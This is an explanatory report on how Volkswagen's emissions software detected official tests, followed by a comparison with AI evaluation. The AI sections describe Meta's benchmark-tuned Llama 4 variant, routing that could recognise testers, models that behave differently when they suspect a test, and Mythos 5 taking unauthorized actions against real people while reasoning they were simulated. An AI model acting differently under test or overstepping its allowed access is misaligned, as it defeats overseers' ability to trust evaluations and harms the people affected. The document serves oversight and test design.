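In a 2017 paper, *How They Did It*, Contag, Li and colleagues analysed the engine-control computer's software, using copies from Volkswagen's website for repair shops and from enthusiasts who modify their cars. The German supplier Bosch made the computer and apparently wrote all the code, while Volkswagen chose the numbers that determined what the code did in each car model. In Bosch's documents, the switch between the two modes has the harmless-sounding name "customer-specific acoustic condition".

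When the engine started, the software checked the air pressure and the temperatures of the coolant, fuel and oil. If these were within set ranges, as they usually were, the car began in test mode. The software then tracked the time t since the car first exceeded a certain speed, and the distance d it had covered. For each official test it knew, it checked whether the distance lay between two curves:

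d_lower(t) ≤ d ≤ d_upper(t)

At FTP-75's average speed, a car covers less than 6 km in ten minutes, so a car that has covered 18 km in that time can't be following that test. Once a car went outside a pair of curves, the software ruled out the corresponding test for the rest of the trip. When the software had ruled out every test, it switched to road mode, which could change the fuel injection and exhaust treatment. Versions from 2009 checked seven pairs of curves, and later versions ten.

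Some later pairs of curves were so far apart that one pair matched ten different official tests. Ordinary trips could match them too, so the software also checked the steering wheel. If the driver kept it turned more than 20 degrees from the centre for over a second, the software ruled out those tests.

The scheme could have been exposed if the software had mistaken a laboratory test for road driving. The opposite error was less risky because it only made the car run cleaner than necessary for a while, but it turned out to cause problems too. According to the Statement of Facts in Volkswagen's plea agreement with the Justice Department, parts began to fail in American cars around 2012. Engineers suspected that the cars were spending too long in test mode, which put more stress on the exhaust system. They decided to start the cars in road mode instead and activate test mode only when the software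 detected a test. To make detection more reliable, they added the steering-wheel check, which a senior manager approved in April 2013.

Contag and colleagues also wrote a program that looks for pairs of such curves. It successfully analysed 924 versions of the engine software and found a potential defeat device in 406 of them, or 44%. In 73 of the 406, Volkswagen had set the curves so that no trip could match, which left 333 with at least one working check. The researchers used whatever versions they could get, so 44% is not an estimate of the share of Volkswagen's cars that used a defeat device.

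The same researchers found a simpler method in a Fiat 500X. Its software reduced how often the car cleaned out its NOx catalyst once the engine had been running for 1,600 seconds. The European test at the time lasted 1,180 seconds. Fiat Chrysler had denied that its diesel cars could detect a test, but a timer can work without detecting one. A tester could expose the timer by driving for longer, but longer driving would not be enough to expose Volkswagen's software in a laboratory that repeated a known test.

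### What Volkswagen gained

Reducing NOx in a diesel engine usually makes something else worse. One method sends part of the exhaust back into the engine, which produces more soot and clogs the soot filter faster. According to New York's lawsuit against Volkswagen, which Contag and colleagues cite, the filter would last 50,000 miles in normal use, when the law required 120,000. Another method stores NOx in a catalyst, which the engine has to clean out every few minutes by burning extra fuel. A third injects a urea solution into the exhaust, and the car needs a tank to hold it.

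Audi, a Volkswagen subsidiary, used the third method in its 3.0-litre engines. Its engineers programmed the cars to inject less urea on the road than in the test. The cars could then have a smaller urea tank and a bigger boot, and go longer between services.

In the Statement of Facts, Volkswagen admits that managers realized they could not design a diesel engine that both met the American limits for 2007 and attracted enough customers. Some engineers objected to the software in 2006, but the manager who heard them decided to go ahead and told those present, in substance, not to get caught. Volkswagen then advertised the cars as "clean diesel".

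### Three cars on Californian roads

The discovery began when the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organization, contracted West Virginia University to measure what European-made diesel cars emitted on American roads. European Commission researchers had already found diesel cars in Europe exceeding their limits by four to seven times on the road. In a presentation on the project, Thiruvengadam (2019), a member of the university's team, put the award at about $69,000 and noted that "serendipity played a major role".

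Thompson, Carder and colleagues put portable instruments in three cars and drove five routes: a motorway near Los Angeles, a mountain road, and the centres of Los Angeles, San Diego and San Francisco (*In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, 2014). The California Air Resources Board (CARB), the state's regulator, also tested two of the cars in its laboratory. The cars are called A, B and C in the study, but WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) confirms that the two with the highest emissions were Volkswagens.

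| Car | NOx control | NOx on the road | NOx in the official city test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (Volkswagen) | Storage catalyst | 15 to 35 times the limit | 0.022 g/km, about half the limit |
| B (Volkswagen) | Urea injection | 5 to 20 times the limit | 0.016 g/km, about 37% of the limit |
| C | Urea injection | Within the limit, but about 10 times over on the mountain road | Not tested |

The usual explanations don't account for gaps this large. The researchers had checked all three cars for fault codes and found none. The instruments and passengers made the two Volkswagens 9% to 11% heavier than in an official test, but Car C carried a larger load and still met the limit on four of the five routes. The engines were already warm, which normally makes emissions lower than after a cold start. The route through central Los Angeles was nearly the same as the one regulators had used to develop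 FTP-75, yet both Volkswagens exceeded the limit on that route after passing the FTP-75 test.

The team also drove Car B from Los Angeles to Seattle and back, a trip of nearly 4,000 km. The car emitted six times the limit on average, but stayed below it on some flat stretches at a steady 120 km/h. A test on those stretches alone would have missed the excess emissions.

Thompson and colleagues did not accuse anyone of cheating, and they limited their conclusions to the three cars. A badly designed system could also work in the laboratory and fail on the road. Regulators needed an explanation from Volkswagen to find out whether the cause was bad design or cheating.

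### From the recall to the admission

Volkswagen employees learned of the results in March 2014. Managers decided to hide the defeat device while appearing to cooperate, and over the next year the company gave regulators false explanations, including driving patterns and technical problems. In December 2014 it began a voluntary recall of nearly half a million cars to update their software. Volkswagen (2015) told Passat owners the work was an "Emissions Service Action". The company also used software updates to add the steering-wheel check to cars already on the road, so an update that regulators understood as a repair made the defeat device more precise.

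CARB tested repaired cars and found that they still exceeded the limit, according to the congressional hearing record *Volkswagen's Emissions Cheating Allegations* (House Committee on Energy and Commerce, 2016). CARB explained in its September 18, 2015, letter to Volkswagen that its engineers had repeatedly run one phase of the official city test. NOx emissions kept rising, although the catalyst was hot enough to work. Repeating the phase broke the familiar test pattern, so excess emissions that had previously shown up only on the road now appeared in the laboratory.

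Regulators could also force an answer by withholding approval of new cars. A manufacturer can't sell a new model year in the US without a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), and California requires separate approval from CARB. By July 2015, both agencies had told Volkswagen that they would not approve its 2016 diesel cars until it explained the emissions. On August 18, managers approved a script that would have continued the deception at the next day's meeting with CARB. At the meeting, an employee ignored the script and revealed that some cars treated their exhaust differently on a dynamometer. Volkswagen formally admitted using the defeat device on September 3.

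The EPA made the case public on September 18, 2015. CARB's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations* reports that the case covered roughly 482,000 cars in the United States, with emissions up to 40 times the limit. Volkswagen's Statement of Facts attributes the figure of about 40 to the West Virginia study, but the highest figure in the study's own summary is 35. According to the committee's record, 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

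The 3.0-litre cars show why a regulator cannot rely on a manufacturer's assurances. In January 2015, CARB refused to approve the 2016 models until Audi confirmed that they did not have the same problem. On March 24, Audi employees falsely assured CARB that the cars did not have it, and CARB approved them the next day. After the September admission, CARB began screening diesel cars for defeat devices. On November 2, the day the EPA issued a second notice of violation, CARB (2015) wrote to Volkswagen, Audi and Porsche about the screening of 3.0-litre cars. Volkswagen denied the charge at first, but Audi admitted on November 19 that the cars contained a defeat device.

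Some employees destroyed documents when they realized the company would soon have to preserve them. In January 2017, Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty to three felonies and pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties, according to the Justice Department's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*. It also had to accept an outside monitor for three years.

### Different limits and enforcement in Europe

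The European NOx limit for diesel cars was 0.18 g/km under the Euro 5 standard, about four times the American limit, so Volkswagen could sell many cars in Europe without the NOx catalysts that its American versions needed. The limit fell to 0.08 g/km under Euro 6, which covered all new cars from September 2015. The West Virginia team's measurements of Car A exceeded even the Euro 5 limit. The car emitted about 0.65 g/km, which was 15 times the American limit and more than three times the Euro 5 limit.

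Both the US and the EU prohibited defeat devices, with similar exceptions, such as protecting the engine from damage. They differed mainly in who enforced the ban. In the US, the EPA approved the cars, could test them later and could seek penalties for each car sold. In the EU, a manufacturer could choose which national authority to seek approval from, and that approval let it sell the type of car in every member state. The manufacturer also paid the laboratory that ran the tests. If another country found a problem, it largely depended on the original authority to act, and that authority might be reluctant to admit a mistake or harm a major local employer.

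American and European owners got different remedies as a result. CARB rejected Volkswagen's first recall plan for the 2.0-litre cars in January 2016. Under the later American settlement, owners could sell their cars back to the company or, if regulators approved a repair, have them modified. European authorities mostly accepted a software update, and owners who wanted money had to negotiate or sue.

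After the scandal, Britain, France and Germany tested almost 150 diesel models on the road and found that the problem went far beyond Volkswagen. About 90% exceeded the limit they had met in the laboratory, and average emissions were more than six times the limit, according to a University of Michigan article on the research. Most of these manufacturers did not deny that their emissions controls weakened on the road, but claimed that the law allowed this to protect the engine.

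### Temperature windows in court

Many of the disputed emission controls worked fully only within a "thermal window", a range of outside temperatures. The European laboratory test took place at 20 to 30°C, so a car could pass it even if its controls weakened on an ordinary spring morning. The software in such a car responded only to temperature and did not need to recognize a test, because the test always took place within the window.

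In December 2020, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that manufacturers could not justify a defeat device by the need to prevent wear or clogging in the engine. In July 2022, it decided three Austrian cases about the software update that Volkswagen had installed to remove its original defeat device. The updated cars fully met the NOx limit only between 15 and 33°C and below an altitude of 1,000 metres. The court found that the update was itself a defeat device, because Europeans often drive in colder weather or at higher altitudes.

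The court allowed an exception only if the device was strictly necessary to prevent sudden damage that would endanger people in a moving car. Even then, a manufacturer can't use a device that would have to operate for most of the year in normal conditions, since the exception would apply more often than the rule. The German authority had approved the update, so the ruling cast doubt on the authority's judgement. In November 2022, the court held that environmental groups must be able to challenge such approvals in national courts.

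A March 2023 ruling gave individual buyers a right to compensation from the manufacturer if a defeat device had caused them damage, even if the manufacturer was only negligent. Germany's highest civil court then set the usual amount at 5% to 15% of the purchase price. In August 2025, the Court of Justice added that a manufacturer can't escape liability merely because an authority approved the car or the device. National courts may deduct the benefit the owner got from using the car, as long as the remaining compensation is adequate.

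Criminal cases against individuals have taken even longer. In May 2025, almost ten years after the admission, a court in Braunschweig convicted four former Volkswagen managers and engineers of fraud. Two received prison sentences and two suspended sentences. The trial of the former chief executive, Martin Winterkorn, who denies the charges, opened in September 2024 but soon stopped because of his health.

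In October 2025, the High Court in London began a trial over diesel cars made by Mercedes-Benz, Ford, Renault, Nissan and Peugeot-Citroën. The companies deny using unlawful defeat devices. The case depends largely on whether they had legitimate technical reasons for their emissions controls, which is harder to settle than whether software contains the profile of an official test.

### What the reforms closed

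Several safeguards existed before 2015 but could not have caught Volkswagen. Conformity-of-production checks, for instance, establish whether the cars leaving a factory match the type the authority approved. Volkswagen's cars did match, because the approved type also had the defeat device. American rules also required tests of cars that had been driven at least 50,000 miles, but these tests were run on a dynamometer with the standard profiles, which the software recognized. As Thompson and colleagues noted in 2014, no American rule required road tests of these cars.

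| Reform | What it made harder | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| On-road tests (EU, from 2017) | Recognizing one fixed speed profile | Weaker controls outside the permitted test conditions |
| Unannounced laboratory and road tests (US, from 2015) | Preparing for a known test | Differences that the chosen tests don't trigger |
| Disclosure of emission strategies (EU, from 2016) | Presenting a hidden strategy later as engine protection | A manufacturer can lie |
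| Wider checks of cars in use (EU, from 2019) | Relying on specially prepared new cars | Authorities can test only a small sample |
| Independent surveillance (EU, from 2020) | Relying on one friendly authority | Countries may still test too little |

In the European on-road test, a driver takes the car on public roads for 90 to 120 minutes while portable instruments measure the exhaust. Each trip includes town, country and motorway driving, but the traffic and route vary. Regulators were already drafting the test before the scandal, and members of the EU drafting group supplied much of the data for ICCT (2014), an on-road study of 15 diesel cars. The test became mandatory for new types of car in September 2017 and for all new cars two years later.

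The on-road rules at first let cars emit 2.1 times the laboratory NOx limit, or 0.168 g/km under Euro 6. The EU justified the allowance by citing the uncertainty of portable instruments and the industry's need for time to adapt. Critics saw it as a way to legalize excess pollution. The EU later reduced the multiple in steps to 1.1, or 0.088 g/km, for new types of car from September 2023.

The US relied more on surprise. A week after announcing the Volkswagen case, the EPA told manufacturers that it was adding checks for defeat devices to its tests, as Fleet Maintenance's *EPA sends Notice of Violation of the Clean Air Act to Volkswagen* reported. CARB announced similar tests for diesel cars. Christopher Grundler, the EPA official in charge, told reporters that the agency would not tell companies what the new tests were. Surprise makes cheating harder, but an honest manufacturer can't reproduce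 a secret test in advance. A regulator can keep a public test for approval and use unannounced ones to look for suspicious differences in the results.

*Catching Defeat Devices* (Bernard, German and colleagues, 2019) describes how systematic testing can reveal suspicious controls without access to the code. A tester might, for example, repeat the official test profile with a warm engine or at a lower temperature. If emissions jump after a change that should make little difference, the manufacturer has to explain why. The jump justifies an investigation but does not prove cheating, because there may be a technical reason for it.

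American law already required manufacturers to list and justify every auxiliary emission control device, meaning any part of the design that adjusts the emission controls in response to conditions such as speed or temperature. Volkswagen left its defeat device off the list. The rule did not reveal the cheating, but it meant Volkswagen had made false statements to the government, which prosecutors could use once the cheating was discovered. Since 2016, the EU has also required manufacturers to describe and justify such devices to the authority that approves their vehicles.

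The 2020 surveillance law is meant to end dependence on one authority. Each EU country must test at least one vehicle for every 40,000 registered in the previous year, whichever country approved it, and at least a fifth of these tests must cover emissions. The European Commission can run its own tests, order recalls throughout the EU and fine manufacturers up to €30,000 per vehicle. Related rules also allow independent laboratories to test cars in use and report their results to the authorities.

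None of these reforms requires regulators to read all of a car's software. Contag and colleagues' program analyzed each software version in less than two minutes on average, but it detects only checks like Volkswagen's and would miss Fiat's timer. Kirill Levchenko, one of the researchers, still concluded in UC San Diego's *Researchers Find Computer Code that Volkswagen Used to Cheat Emissions Tests* that dynamometer testing "is just not enough anymore".

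### Whether real emissions fell

The TRUE Initiative, which measures the exhaust of passing cars with roadside sensors, found that diesel cars approved under Europe's new on-road rules emitted far less NOx than earlier ones. Each reading lasts less than a second, so it reveals little about one car, but thousands of readings give a good average for a model or an emissions standard. Drivers don't know in advance that they will pass a sensor, and the car's software has no test procedure to recognize.

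The on-road test probably caused much of this improvement. The laboratory limit was 0.08 g/km for both the early Euro 6 diesels and those that also had to pass on the road, so it can't explain the difference between them. Better catalysts made the reduction possible, but Car C's results on most routes suggest that manufacturers could have fitted more effective equipment earlier. The scandal may also have made companies more careful, and roadside measurements can't separate that effect from that of the new rules.

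Another reason total NOx from cars fell is that Europeans bought far fewer diesels. Diesels made up more than half of new cars in the EU in 2015 and about one in eight in 2024. A city's air can therefore improve even if the remaining diesel cars are no cleaner, so air quality is a poor measure of whether the tests work.

Repairs to older cars had mixed results. In the US, CARB and the EPA approved a modification for the 2015 models that added a second NOx sensor and replaced a catalyst. CARB expected it to cut the excess emissions by 80% to 90%, which would still leave those cars above their original limit. In Europe, the main remedy was the software update that the Court of Justice later found to contain another defeat device. Millions of diesel cars that predate the on-road rules are still in use there, and the new tests don't reduce their emissions because they apply only to new models.

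## AI systems that differ between the test and the market

Testers can check AI systems with the method that exposed Volkswagen, which is to compare the same product under official conditions and in ordinary use and have the company explain any large difference. But the legal pressure on AI companies is weaker. American regulators could keep Volkswagen's 2016 diesels off the market until the company explained their emissions, while AI companies have mostly shared models with outside testers voluntarily. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, reported that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, did not get to examine Mythos 5.1 before its release. It was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out.

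A test of an AI system can mislead in three ways. The company can submit a different system from the one it sells, its software can recognize testers and treat them differently, or the model itself can behave differently when its situation looks like a test. The first two require a deliberate choice by the company, like the one Volkswagen's managers made, but the third can happen without anyone at the company having planned it.

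### The Llama 4 that voters saw

The best-known case of a special system involves LMArena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one to produce a public ranking. When Meta launched its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it advertised an LMArena score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version" of Llama 4 Maverick, according to the announcement quoted in Willison's *Llama 4*. That version ranked second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, but *Llama's Mixture of Vision-Language Experts* notes that it was a variation optimized for conversation and not the model Meta had released.

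Meta had disclosed that the version was experimental, and the name of its LMArena entry ended in "Experimental", but Meta had not made clear that it had tuned this version to please human voters. LMArena criticized Meta for this in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025). It also released more than 2,000 of the comparisons for public review and added the downloadable model to its site. A Meta spokesperson replied that "we experiment with all types of custom variants" (The Verge Today, *Meta llama 4 maverick benchmarks gaming*).

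The released model ranked 32nd on April 12, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* lists GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro among the models above it, most of which had been available for some time.

A fall of 30 places sounds enormous, but The Decoder warns that the differences in score are often marginal. On the Elo scale, which LMArena borrowed from chess, a model that leads another by D points should win this share of votes:

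P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

A model with a 100-point lead wins 64% of the votes, and one with a 20-point lead wins only 53%. In a crowded ranking, a model can drop many places because of a difference that most users would barely notice.

LMArena promised to update its policies so that evaluations would be fair and reproducible. It also decided to score only the unmodified Maverick from then on, according to Tech Edition.

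Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the problem went beyond one entry. They found that Meta had privately tested 27 variants on the site before releasing Llama 4. A company that tests many variants and publishes only the best result gains from luck as well as quality. Suppose all 27 are equally good and chance typically shifts a score by 10 points. The highest score will be about 20 points too high on average, enough to raise the model's predicted win rate against an equally good rival from 50% to 53%.

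LMArena replied that its policy on private testing was public and open to all providers, and it disputed some of the paper's data and simulations. New votes after a release would also gradually correct a score that was high by chance, but not one that a company had raised by tailoring a model to voters' tastes and then releasing a different model, as with Maverick.

The episode was less serious than Volkswagen's deception because LMArena's ranking is neither a safety test nor a condition for selling a model. People also discovered it within days, largely because Meta had published the released model's weights, which let LMArena rank that model separately. If Meta had kept the weights private and offered only the experimental version through its API, voters would have had nothing to compare it with.

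A tested system can also differ from the released one for ordinary reasons. The American evaluation group METR (2026) published its findings on Mythos 5.2 on November 9, the day of the release. METR openly states that the findings date from September 23 and concern an early snapshot of the model, but readers can't tell how much Anthropic changed in the 47 days between. A regulator would therefore need to run a short repeat test on the final version.

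### Software that recognizes testers

A provider could cheat on safety tests, as Volkswagen did on emissions tests, while using the same model weights for everyone. Its routing software could detect requests that come from a safety institute's account or a university's internet address, or that contain questions from a well-known test, and apply stricter filters only to those requests.

No AI company appears to have been publicly caught giving safety testers a different system from the one it sells. That is only mildly reassuring, because few outsiders have looked systematically and a well-designed scheme would be hard to detect. Companies in other industries have done similar things. In 2017 The New York Times reported that the ride-hailing company Uber had used a program called Greyball, which relied on clues such as payment cards to identify city officials who were investigating the company,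 then showed them cars that did not exist.

The closest publicly known AI case is Fable 5, which launched with a hidden limit on its help with building advanced language models. The limit depended on the subject of a request, not on who made it. Even so, a researcher who didn't know about the limit might have underestimated how well Fable 5 could do such work.

Companies also openly treat testers differently from customers, often for good reasons. When AISI tested the hacking abilities of Mythos 5 in the summer of 2026, the model ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that Fable 5 has, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Testing without safeguards is the right way to find out what a model can do, but the results don't describe the product that Fable customers use.

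A regulator could check whether a provider secretly treats it differently from other customers by buying ordinary accounts under names the provider doesn't know, then sending the same requests through those accounts and its official one. The requests would need to be new, since software can recognize a published test no matter who sends it. If the official account got consistently safer answers, the provider would have to explain why.

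### Models that react to signs of a test

Using an anonymous account and new questions would not solve the problem if the model detects signs of a test. A request may be unusually tidy, the files in a simulated office may all date from the same morning, or a password may be left where a dishonest employee would look for it. Researchers call a model's recognition that it is being tested "evaluation awareness".

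UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that in 96% of cases in one test, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model acts as its developer intends. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading it, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the same work. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reported similar findings for Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

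The 96% figure does not mean that Mythos 5.2 misbehaved in 96% of cases, or that it pretended to be safe. It also does not mean that the model concluded it was being tested, only that it considered the possibility. A model that also considered this possibility in nearly every real conversation would be bad at telling tests from real use, however often it was right during tests.

Some simple algebra shows why the rate in real use matters so much. Let s be the share of test runs in which a model considers that it is being tested, and q the same share in real use. Let a be its rate of misconduct when it considers this, and b its rate when it doesn't. If nothing else affects its conduct, the difference between real use and the test is:

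(s − q)(b − a)

The gap disappears if the model is equally likely in both settings to consider that it may be in a test (s = q), or if considering this doesn't change how often it misbehaves (a = b). The next table uses AISI's 96% for s. The other numbers are invented: the model misbehaves 1% of the time when it considers that it may be in a test and 20% when it doesn't.

| Share of real sessions in which the model considers a test | Misconduct in the test | Misconduct in real use |
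|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.8% | 14.3% |
| 60% | 1.8% | 8.6% |
| 90% | 1.8% | 2.9% |

The regulator sees only the middle column, which is the same in every row. It would help to look separately at the runs in which the model showed no sign of suspicion, but a test of 500 runs would contain only about 20 of them. If the model behaved well in all 20, its true rate of misconduct in such runs could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. The model may also recognize a test without saying so. Anthropic reported in its system card for Mythos 5 that evaluation awareness was significant and "not always verbalized", and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that such awareness may be more common than the company believes.

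### Does suspicion make models behave better?

A small experiment suggests that an AI model can behave better when it is told it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) placed the new Fable model in an environment that offered an illegitimate shortcut. Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The same sentence barely affected Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. The author calls the work very tentative, and this result comes from a single environment.

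OpenAI researchers compared how six models behaved in safety tests with how they made comparable decisions in real use (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026, *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*). The tests covered long tasks in which a model meets a warning, restriction or obstacle and has to respond appropriately. All six models did worse in the tests, the reverse of Volkswagen's pattern. Telling the models that they were being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling them the test's purpose improved their results substantially, and telling them a wrong purpose worsened their results.

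The two findings may be compatible. The sentence added to Fable's prompt revealed that the benchmark measured behaviour, a strong hint about its purpose. A model that only suspects it is being tested may wrongly guess that it has to finish the task at any cost, and ignore a warning it would have respected in real work.

A model can also commit serious misconduct while suspecting that it is being tested. During AISI's cybersecurity test, Mythos 5 was supposed to retrieve data from a simulated network, but it also had access to the real internet. In 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic, it took unauthorized actions that affected real people and organizations. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were part of the test.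 It also attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend that testers treat such misconduct as important evidence even if the model describes the victims as simulated in its reasoning.

XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better in this kind of test, but that AISI and Anthropic disagree on whether the cause was improved training or awareness of being tested. Good results alone can't establish which explanation is right.

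Other published rates of evaluation awareness measure different things from AISI's 96%. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* cites a figure of about 29% for Mythos Preview, the share of transcripts in which the model privately considered that it might be in a test. Anthropic examined Mythos 5.2's internal calculations and found that awareness of a test was connected to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that Anthropic did not report whether those choices became safer or more dangerous, or by how much. A regulator would need that information to correct a test result.

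Testers can respond by making tests more realistic. UK AISI built a simulation of a coding agent at work inside an AI company. Models considered the possibility of a test much less often in this simulation than in the open-source tool it was based on. The institute also gave the simulation tasks summarized from its staff's use of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. If a model finds a real task suspicious, the cause may be the task rather than the simulation. The related *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) examines whether models sabotage safety research and whether they can distinguish a test from real use.

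Making tests more realistic only helps so much, and Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside testers also need access to models' internals. Testers could then look for unstated awareness of being tested, or suppress it with steering vectors and see whether the model's behavior changes. According to *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, Apollo gave strong evaluation awareness as one reason it could not properly assess the alignment of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6.

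Contag and colleagues found Volkswagen's device by searching its software for pairs of curves. A model's weights contain no comparable lines of code for an inspector to find. A model may also behave differently in tests without any engineer having intended it. Anthropic's published principles for Claude, for example, ask it to behave consistently whether or not it thinks it is being tested. But a company that knows its model behaves worse outside tests, and still uses the test results to sell it, is choosing to rely on misleading results.

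### Cars and AI compared

An exhaust test measures a physical quantity, such as grams of NOx, that means the same thing in any laboratory. Engineers can also estimate what a working catalyst should achieve on the road, which is why the Volkswagens' road results needed an explanation. Deciding whether an AI's answer is dangerous requires judgement, and even the automated judges in Lipphardt and colleagues' study disagreed widely, so a company can dispute the grading as well as the test. Nobody can calculate how often a model should refuse in Tamil from its refusals in English. However, exhaust disperses within minutes, whereas testers can keep an AI's answers word for word and let a second authority grade them again years later.

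An AI provider can also change its product much faster than a car maker can. Volkswagen had to ask owners to bring their cars to workshops for a software update, and many copies of the original software survived for researchers to analyse. An AI provider can replace the model behind a name for a whole country in an evening and restore the original the next morning, possibly leaving no copy outside the company. A one-time approval therefore gives less assurance for AI than for a car, and the Institute for Security and Technology argues that control should depend more on monitoring after release and on repeated authorization. Fast replacement also lets a corrected model reach every user at once, while old diesels stay on the road for years. Outsiders can test an online model every day and record when its behaviour changes, whereas the West Virginia team could measure only three cars.

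Chance plays a larger part in AI tests than in car emissions tests. A car's emissions vary with traffic and weather, but Volkswagen could not plausibly blame bad luck for excess emissions over hours of driving. An AI company can often dismiss a single dangerous answer as a rare accident, and it may be right. If a model gives a dangerous answer to one sensitive request in 10,000, a tester who sends 1,000 such requests has less than a 10% chance of seeing one, but a service that receives a million of them a day would give about 100 dangerous answers daily. Testers can use software to send exactly the same request thousands of times, in two countries at once, without the variations in engine temperature and driving speed that affect car tests.

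Perhaps the biggest disadvantage for people testing an online chatbot is that the provider sees every query, along with the tester's account name and internet address. The West Virginia researchers could drive to Seattle without Volkswagen watching their instruments. A chatbot provider could react while the test is still running, or train its next model on the questions. Testers can keep their questions private by running open weights on their own computers, but this does not test the company's online service.

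The same visibility could help investigators afterwards. A provider's logs can record which model, filters and instructions handled each request, a far more complete history than they could get from a diesel car. Because the company controls those logs and could alter them, an inspector would want to check them against answers that testers had saved independently.

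## Checking a model's identity from its answers

Saved answers can also help testers work out which model a service is running, because language models have stable habits. Parikh (2026) notes in *Forty Questions* that a model that answers "petrichor" when most others answer "lavender" tends to give the same answer when asked again. A tester can compare such habits across two endpoints (the addresses at which an API offers a model) without seeing any weights.

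The comparison usually starts from a null hypothesis, an assumption that the tester tries to disprove. Here the assumption is that both endpoints would give any particular answer with the same probability:

H₀: P(y | x) = Q(y | x) for every prompt x in the test

P(y | x) is the probability that the first endpoint answers prompt x with the text y, and Q(y | x) is the same probability for the second endpoint. The tester measures how much the two sets of answers differ, then calculates how often chance would produce a difference at least that large if the endpoints were the same. If that probability is below a threshold such as 5%, the tester rejects the hypothesis that the endpoints are the same. Rejecting the hypothesis when it is true is a false alarm. A test's power is its probability of detecting a real difference.

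The hypothesis is about answers, so rejecting it does not prove that the weights differ. Two endpoints with identical weights will answer differently if their system prompts differ. A tester who finds no difference may have asked too few questions.

### Comparing two sets of answers

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, measured the difference with a quantity called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). For a single prompt, the formula is:

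MMD = E[k(y, y′)] + E[k(z, z′)] − 2E[k(y, z)]

Here y and y′ are two answers from the first endpoint, z and z′ are two answers from the second, and E is the average over all such pairs. The kernel k measures how similar two answers are. Gao and colleagues got the best results with a simple kernel that counts the positions at which both answers have the same token (a word or part of a word). If both endpoints serve the same model, answers from different endpoints should be as similar as answers from the same endpoint, so the MMD should be close to zero.

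Suppose a tester asks each endpoint three times for a fruit and its colour. The first endpoint answers "red apple", "red apple" and "green apple". The second answers "red pear", "green pear" and "green pear". The three pairs of answers from the first endpoint share two, one and one words, an average of 4/3, and the second endpoint has the same average. The nine pairs that combine one answer from each endpoint share four words in total, an average of 4/9. The MMD is 4/3 + 4/3 − 2 × 4/9 = 16/9, or about 1.8.

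A permutation test shows whether 1.8 is unusually large. The tester divides the six answers into two groups of three in all ten possible ways. Only the real division and one that separates the red fruit from the green give an MMD of 1.8. Chance would therefore produce a gap this large 20% of the time, so six answers are not enough. Real tests have too many possible divisions to try them all, so the software tries several hundred or a thousand at random.

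In simulations with 25 prompts and an average of 10 answers to each, the test had a median power of 77.4% against models with rounded weights or hidden watermarks. Gao and colleagues then used it in the summer of 2024 on 31 endpoints where nine companies offered Meta's Llama models. They compared each endpoint's answers with those from Meta's published weights, run at two common levels of precision, and flagged the endpoint only if its answers differed from those at both levels.

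The test flagged 11 of the 31 endpoints: four from Perplexity, three from Amazon, two from Groq, and one each from Fireworks and Replicate. The paper discloses that one of the researchers co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed.

These 11 endpoints may not all have run different weights from the published ones, because rounding, altered settings or a hidden system prompt could also explain why their answers differed. Some of the differences were large. One Perplexity endpoint was about as far from Meta's model as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. The audit is now more than two years old, so it is not evidence of what these companies serve today.

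### Ranking answers with a reference model

If a model's weights are public, a tester can run a reference copy and check an API's answers against it. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) collected one answer to each of 100 prompts from the API being tested and 100 answers to each prompt from their own copy of the model.

Their method first gives each answer a score. At every step, the reference model lists all possible next tokens from the most to the least likely. The score is the average logarithm of the places that the answer's tokens take in these lists, so an answer made of predictable tokens gets a low score. The endpoint's answer then gets a rank r among the reference answers:

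r = (L + U × T) / m

L is the number of reference answers with a lower score than the endpoint's answer, T is the number with the same score, U is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties, and m is the number of reference answers, which is 100. If the endpoint's answer is less predictable than 97 of the reference answers and ties with none, its rank is 0.97.

If both models are the same, ranks from many prompts should spread evenly between 0 and 1. The Cramér–von Mises statistic measures how uneven they are:

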